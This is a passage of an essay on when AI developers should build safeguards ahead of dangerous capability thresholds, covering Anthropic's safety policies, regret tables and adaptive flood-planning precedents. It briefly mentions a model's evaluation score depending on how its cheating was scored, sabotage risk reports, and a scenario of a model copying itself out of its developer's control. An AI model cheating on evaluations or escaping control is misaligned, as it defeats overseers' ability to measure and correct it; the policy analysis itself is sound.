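A testing interval measured in months has the opposite problem, because models improve more between tests when progress speeds up. In the invented example, six months covers one and a half of the two doublings left before the threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 changes, called a six-month interval acceptable at the time but less so as models came closer to being dangerous and progress accelerated. It preferred testing each final model before release, but admitted that this costs money, delays the release and encourages companies to rush the tests.

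Anthropic also used an easier ability as an early warning. Under its May 2025 policy, it watched for a model that could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks without help, and aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time one could. This plan adjusts automatically if progress speeds up, unlike a forecast date, though any precursor may give too little notice.

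Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, has no numerical buffer. It calls for strong arguments that a model is safe at each threshold and suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible. The AI research threshold gives some warning because an expected doubling in the rate of progress is enough to meet it, as in Anthropic's November declaration. But the policy does not specify how far ahead Anthropic has to expect the doubling, so the warning could be shorter than the lead time safeguards need.

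### Switching on safeguards without proof

A developer can also build in caution by acting when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on. In its report on the decision, Anthropic said that Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, though it had not determined that it did. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate models that monitor inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material on weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls, one of which limited how fast data could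 leave the secure systems, so that stealing the model's weights would take longer.

This approach avoids a delay only if the developer has already finished the safeguards. Anthropic began preparing its safeguards before it knew which model would need them. If it had started only when the tests on Opus 4 proved inconclusive, and preparation had again taken seven months or more, it would have had to postpone the release or rely on weaker measures. Anthropic said that acting early let it develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them, and that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

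OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks using a browser and other tools. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

Precautionary safeguards become less informative when tests can no longer rule out a crossing for any new model. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than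 Opus 4.5, so that it did not depend on that judgement alone. If a developer switches on safeguards early and never establishes whether the model needed them, forecasters also can't score their predictions against a known crossing.

### The case against wide buffers

A buffer long enough to cover an early crossing is usually longer than necessary. With σ at 0.5 and a tolerated chance of 5%, the invented developer's safeguards will typically be ready four and a half months before the crossing. The staff who built them could have spent that time on other work, and the safeguards may need changes before anyone uses them.

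Delaying the model does more harm because it also delays the benefits. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of several months could lead to many deaths, and C_early would be much higher than the cost of idle staff. He still concludes that developers should slow down enough for risk prevention to keep up.

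False alarms can do harm even when they cause no delay. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, such as those from biologists. If developers repeatedly announce that a model might be dangerous and nothing happens, people may stop taking the warnings seriously, or managers may set the next buffer too short. However, a 5% tolerance should produce runs of quiet outcomes, so such a run does not by itself show that the buffer was too wide.

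Supporters of wide buffers answer that building safeguards early does not require switching them on early or slowing down the model. Anthropic worked on ASL-3 while still releasing models under weaker protections. Developers can also limit the harm from a false alarm by keeping safeguards narrow. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures against misuse covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did not try to block isolated, commonly available facts. Early safeguards still compete for staff. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, after earlier moves that mainly affected its training and inference teams.

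Competition makes a delay harder to justify. According to WPXI, Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. If the hypothetical developer had to delay its model to get its 3.8-month buffer, it might lose its whole lead. The world would be no safer if a rival then released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has used this argument in its policy since February 2026 to explain why it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

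The policy promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the rewritten policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Stelling and colleagues warn more generally that if companies judge their risk against their competitors', standards could weaken across the industry.

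The competitive argument against delaying a release is strongest when rivals are close and would release a similar model without adequate safeguards. It is weaker when the delay is short, and it does not justify starting to build safeguards late. Delay may also cost companies less than they fear. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, though Amodei's essay that day also covered many other topics, and a single day's share price is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

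Amodei's proposed remedy is regulation that would block every developer from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Companies covered by the rule would then lose much less ground to each other by waiting, so they could leave wider buffers. Waiting would still delay the models' benefits, and developers in countries without the rule could still catch up.

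## Planning that does not depend on a single predicted date

The start-date formula needs a median wait and a measure of its spread, and the developer in the invented example had both. Some planners doubt that anyone can estimate these reliably for AI. Forecasts of the same milestones differ by years, and METR's runs of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. When nobody can defend a single probability distribution, these planners compare the available actions across many possible futures and choose one that does acceptably well in nearly all of them.

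The approach comes mainly from environmental planning. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research institute RAND, calls the problem deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely different values of the unknowns are, or how to compare good and bad outcomes. AI thresholds have all three problems. Researchers dispute whether AI or spending caused the acceleration of 2026, they give different dates for the next crossing, and they disagree about how much harm a delay does.

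### Testing a plan against many futures

Lempert and colleagues call their method robust decision making. Analysts first list the actions available now, the uncertainties outside the planner's control, how these might interact, and the standards different people would use to judge the result. For the invented developer, the actions include different start dates and safeguards, and the uncertainties include the doubling time and the elicitation gap. A computer model then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one possible future with one plan.

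The analysts pick a plan that looks promising, and the computer searches for futures in which the plan does badly. They change the plan or propose another, and search again. They also ask people to suggest surprises that the model left out. The process produces a plan that held up in most of the futures tested and a description of those in which it failed, but it cannot prove that the plan is the best one. The decision makers then decide whether to protect themselves against the futures in which the plan failed or accept the risk.

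The model has to produce a wide variety of futures, but it does not have to predict which one will happen. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some implausible futures than omit an important one. They recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. A planner in 1893 could not have known which commentators to believe, but could have tested a policy against all 74 predictions.

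Their demonstration concerned economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They rejected a series of plans before finding one that did well across a wide range of futures and under four ways of valuing the results. That plan set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless the costs rose too high. RAND staff stood in for the interested parties, and the study was too simple to support policy recommendations.

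### A regret table for the invented developer

To compare plans, Lempert and colleagues use a measure from the statistician L. J. Savage. The regret of a plan is the difference between its result and the best result that any of the available plans would have achieved in the same future. In terms of cost,

regret of a plan in a given future = its cost − the lowest cost of any plan in that future.

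Suppose the invented developer believes the crossing could come after 4, 9 or 18 months but can't say how likely each date is. Each month that finished safeguards go unused counts as a loss of 1, and each month that a dangerous model lacks them counts as a loss of 20. The developer can start its nine-month build now, wait three months for better evidence, or start now and add an interim safeguard. The interim safeguard adds 10 to the total loss, is ready at month 3, and halves the harm from then until the full safeguards are ready.

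If the developer starts now and the crossing comes at month 4, the model is unprotected for five months, which costs 100. The interim safeguard reduces the harm to 50 and the total cost to 60. The table gives each plan's cost, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | Crossing at 4 months | Crossing at 9 months | Crossing at 18 months | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 100 (40) | 0 (0) | 9 (3) | 40 |
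| Start in three months | 160 (100) | 60 (60) | 6 (0) | 100 |
| Start now with interim safeguard | 60 (0) | 10 (10) | 19 (13) | 13 |

The plan with the interim safeguard is the cheapest only if the crossing comes early, but it never costs more than 13 above the best alternative. A developer that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose this plan without assigning a probability to any of the dates.

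The choice also requires only a rough estimate of the harm from an unprotected month. The plan with the interim safeguard has the smallest maximum regret as long as an unprotected month is more than about nine times as bad as an idle one. A planner who puts that ratio at 15 and one who puts it at 100 can therefore agree on the plan.

### Plans that change course

A planner can also decide in advance how to change the plan as evidence arrives. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a ten-step method for this. Planners define success and the main uncertainties, identify where the present policy might fall short, and list possible actions. Under several scenarios, they estimate each action's "sell-by date", when it will no longer meet the objectives. They then join the actions into sequences, drawn like a metro map with interchanges where one action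 reaches its sell-by date and another can take over. They choose a few preferred sequences and decide what to monitor and which readings should trigger a change. Finally, they write the plan, carry out the first actions and begin monitoring.

Haasnoot and colleagues applied this to the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to large parts of the Netherlands. They estimated that the existing policy would suffice for about 30 years and that small improvements would add about ten. Raising the lake by 1.1 metres in spring would work beyond 2100, but the country would not need a rise that large before 2080. The government could therefore postpone raising the lake, as long as planning rules kept new buildings from getting in the way.

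The sell-by dates depended on how success was defined. Later modelling suggested that the existing policy might last about 50 years if the country accepted a water shortage once every ten years, while the 30-year estimate turned out to correspond to a shortage only once in a hundred years. A developer that rewrites its capability thresholds similarly changes the dates in its plan.

### Ten years of the Thames plan

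London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, is a precedent for this kind of planning. England's Environment Agency and its partners published it in 2012. The plan assumes that the sea will rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but can adapt to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to the agency's five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). It contains several possible pathways and a procedure for switching between them. Officials check indicators such as the condition of the defences every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

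The first full update came in 2023. The table combines dates from the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023).

| Part of the plan | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Choose how to replace the Thames Barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the replacement working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
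| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The sea had risen about as fast as the planners expected, so the date for replacing the barrier stayed at 2070. But the Environment Agency moved the decision ten years earlier to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction, and tripled its upper estimate of how long the downstream planning would take. It made these changes mainly because it needed a better estimate of its own lead times, which suggests that AI developers should review theirs as often as they review their predictions of crossing dates.

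In the review, the agency kept all the barrier options open. The 2012 plan had favoured two of them, but by 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together. If the agency had committed to one of the two favourites in 2012, it could not have used that information.

The precedent has limits. Sea level changes slowly enough for a review every five years, whereas in the invented example the best time horizon doubles fifteen times in five years. One successful review is also weak evidence for the method. Haasnoot and colleagues quote earlier researchers who pointed out that following a single plan can't prove a planning method works without a competing plan to compare it with.

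### How early a trigger must be

A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that starts a planned action. It is useful only if

warning time ≥ detection delay + lead time.

The warning time runs from when a model reaches the trigger level until a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the invented developer tests every two months and takes another month to confirm a result. Detection can take up to three months and the safeguards take nine, so the developer needs twelve months of warning. At four months per doubling, the trigger has to be three doublings below the threshold. The best model's measured horizon is at that level now. If the model is one doubling better than its score, the developer should have acted four months ago.

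The interim safeguard takes only three months to build, so it needs six months of warning, or one and a half doublings. Even with the elicitation margin, the best model will not reach that level for another two months. A developer may therefore need several triggers for the same threshold, each matched to a different safeguard's lead time.

A trigger at a fixed level of ability gives less warning when progress speeds up. If doublings take two months instead of four, three doublings take six months, half the time the developer needs. The developer could add a trigger based on the pace of progress, for instance by recalculating the other triggers whenever its estimate of the doubling time falls below three months. Cheaper tests can also lengthen the detection delay, as they did in the simulations described earlier.

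Noise makes the choice of indicator harder. In the earlier example, one measurement of the horizon had a standard error of 0.7 doublings, so a trigger based on it could easily fire almost three months early or late. Waiting for a second test would prevent some false alarms but add two months to the delay, so the trigger would need to be half a doubling lower. Haasnoot and colleagues describe the same difficulty with rivers, where peak flows vary too much from year to year to be a good sign of climate change. Sea level, population and land use change gradually and are easier to interpret. The number of chips a developer has installed is a similarly steady indicator for AI, but it is only loosely connected with any particular dangerous ability.

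A sudden jump in ability can shorten or eliminate the warning a trigger gives. If the best model gains an extra doubling just after reaching the hypothetical developer's trigger, the warning falls from twelve months to eight, and the safeguards may be four months late. If it gains three doublings at once, it passes the trigger and the threshold together. A jump of similar size may have happened in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared to exceed AISI's faster cyber trend by more than three doublings.

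### What can wait and what cannot

Haasnoot and colleagues end their planning process by separating the actions to take immediately from those that can wait. An action can wait if, in the earliest future that the planner takes seriously, a warning would still arrive in time to complete it. In the regret table, that future has a crossing at month 4. The full safeguards take nine months, so they can't wait. The interim safeguard takes three months and could wait one month, but the next test is two months away, so the developer would learn nothing by waiting.

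Some actions are urgent because they keep later choices open. In the Dutch example, the government needed planning rules that would allow it to raise the lake later. Engineers could also design for a higher lake whenever they had to replace a sluice or dam anyway. A developer might train staff on a safeguard or reserve time with outside reviewers long before it knows whether it will need them. Publishing a model's weights limits later choices, because the developer can postpone it but can't undo it.

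A flexible plan can also lower regret if the tests are good enough. Suppose the hypothetical developer starts both safeguards now and reviews the evidence at month 3. If the crossing looks far off, it pauses the full build for nine months and finishes at month 18. In the late future, this avoids nine idle months, so the cost falls from 19 to 10 and the plan's largest regret falls from 13 to 10. But if the developer wrongly pauses when the crossing comes at month 9, the model has only the interim safeguard for nine months, and the cost rises from 10 to 100. If the two futures are equally likely and the developer always recognises the late one, the option to pause lowers the expected cost only if the developer wrongly pauses in fewer than one in ten cases where the crossing comes early.

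Lempert and colleagues recognise that decision makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive so they can put off hard choices. In the regret table, waiting three months for better evidence is the worst plan by a wide margin. Anyone who promises to act later should therefore name the trigger for acting and set aside enough money and staff to respond when it occurs.

### If-then commitments in AI policy

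AI policy researchers call a trigger with a promised response an if-then commitment. The most developed examples are AI companies' safety policies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes each policy as a set of capability thresholds, with a promise to add protection or stop developing and deploying more capable systems if a model reaches one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to write policies of this kind, and 17 Chinese developers later made similar commitments.

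Companies have kept some of these commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI both switched on safeguards when they could no longer rule out that a model needed them, as described earlier. Promises to halt or withhold a model have proved less durable. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes firm commitments to do so if the required safeguards are missing. That description no longer fits Anthropic's policy, which since February 2026 has promised a delay only in certain competitive situations.

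An if-then commitment can also fail because its "if" is too vague. Pistillo collects criticisms that developers define their thresholds too loosely to serve as triggers. For example, one of OpenAI's early thresholds referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable observers could disagree about what that includes. The UK government has recommended tests specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree whether a model had reached the threshold. Pistillo would replace today's thresholds with a shared list of precursors, drawn up by standards bodies. That would make the triggers easier for outsiders to check, though precursors may give too little warning, as described earlier.

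Several researchers have tried to apply ideas about deep uncertainty to AI policy more widely. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) draw on public health and climate policy to propose principles for when regulators should intervene and at what level of risk. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments should choose rules for their own use of AI that would work in several possible futures up to 2030.

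Mengesha recommends robust decision making for frontier AI and suggests a public registry of planned responses to possible crises. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a developer's control but can't improve itself further. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plan were met.

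A registry of this kind might ease the competitive problem with safety buffers, because a developer could see whether its rivals had promised to slow down at the same point. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know exactly how much was needed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. A shared trigger would replace an uncertain threshold with an observation that everyone could check. But Mengesha also explains that companies may resist because specific promises limit their freedom, while most of the benefits go to others. Too many false alarms would also create pressure to weaken the triggers. The registry is only a proposal, so there is no evidence yet on whether companies would file honest plans or follow them.

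### Choosing the futures

Critics can object that the planner decides the result by choosing which futures to include. If the crossing at month 4 is removed from the regret table, the largest regret is 3 for starting now and 13 for adding the interim safeguard, so the recommendation changes. Anyone who wanted to avoid the interim safeguard could do so just by calling an early crossing implausible.

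Lempert and colleagues accept that their method is most vulnerable when the set of scenarios is too narrow. They address this by having a computer search for futures in which the favoured plan fails, and by involving people who disagree with one another. Someone can still leave out an important future, but others can see that it is missing and add it. The same omission is harder to notice in a forecast that gives only a median and a standard deviation.

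Including more futures creates another problem, because one extreme case can determine the choice. Suppose the developer can also pause all training, which costs 100 in every future and prevents all the harm. In the original table, the pause has a largest regret of 100, so the developer would reject it. Now add a future in which the crossing comes at month 4 and each unprotected month costs 200 instead of 20. The plan with the interim safeguard costs 510 in that future, so its largest regret rises to 410, and the pause becomes the recommended plan. The recommendation is the same whether the chance of the extreme future is one in two or one in a million. If the other three futures are equally likely, the pause has the lower average cost only when the extreme future is at least 15% likely.

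This sensitivity to remote possibilities is one of several flaws in Savage's rule that Lempert and colleagues acknowledge. The rule also gives a view the same weight whether one person holds it or a thousand do. They therefore look for plans with small regret in most futures, describe the futures where the regret is larger, and leave people to decide how seriously to take those.

That decision again depends on probabilities. The interim safeguard costs 10 and prevents 50 of harm if the crossing comes at month 4, so it lowers the average cost only if the chance of that crossing exceeds 20%. A developer that buys it to reduce average costs is acting as if the chance were at least that high, even if it claims to have no estimate. Waiting three months has the lowest average cost only if the chance of the late crossing exceeds 95%.

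The defence is that these judgements are easier than a full forecast. The developer only has to decide whether an early crossing is more or less likely than 20%, and people with quite different forecasts may agree on the answer. Lempert and colleagues recommend that whenever analysts use probabilities, they check how far those probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. If almost everyone's estimate is on the same side of 20%, the dispute about the exact distribution doesn't matter for that decision.

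### When the quantile rule is better

When there is some reason to trust a forecast, the quantile rule, which sets the start date from a tolerated chance of being late, makes better use of it than the regret table does. If a well-tested forecast gave the early crossing a 2% chance, the interim safeguard would cost 10 and prevent an average of 1 in harm. A developer following the regret table would still adopt the safeguard, because the table doesn't include the 2%. A developer with a long record of similar forecasts should use the quantile rule, particularly if the crossing is near, the tolerated chance is not very small, and the only question is when to start.

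The regret table is more useful than the quantile rule when forecasters can't agree on a distribution, when the plan covers many years, or when the choice is between different kinds of action. In the invented example, the quantile rule shows how late the developer is starting, but not whether an interim safeguard would be worth adopting.

A developer can also combine the two methods by applying the quantile rule to several distributions. With a tolerated chance of 5%, the safeguards must be ready in about three and a half months if σ is 0.5, and in about two if it is 0.8. The build takes nine months, so the developer should start immediately whichever σ is right. The interim safeguard is also worthwhile under the log-normal forecast with a median of eight months and a σ of 0.5, since it would prevent about 17 in harm on average, against its cost of 10.
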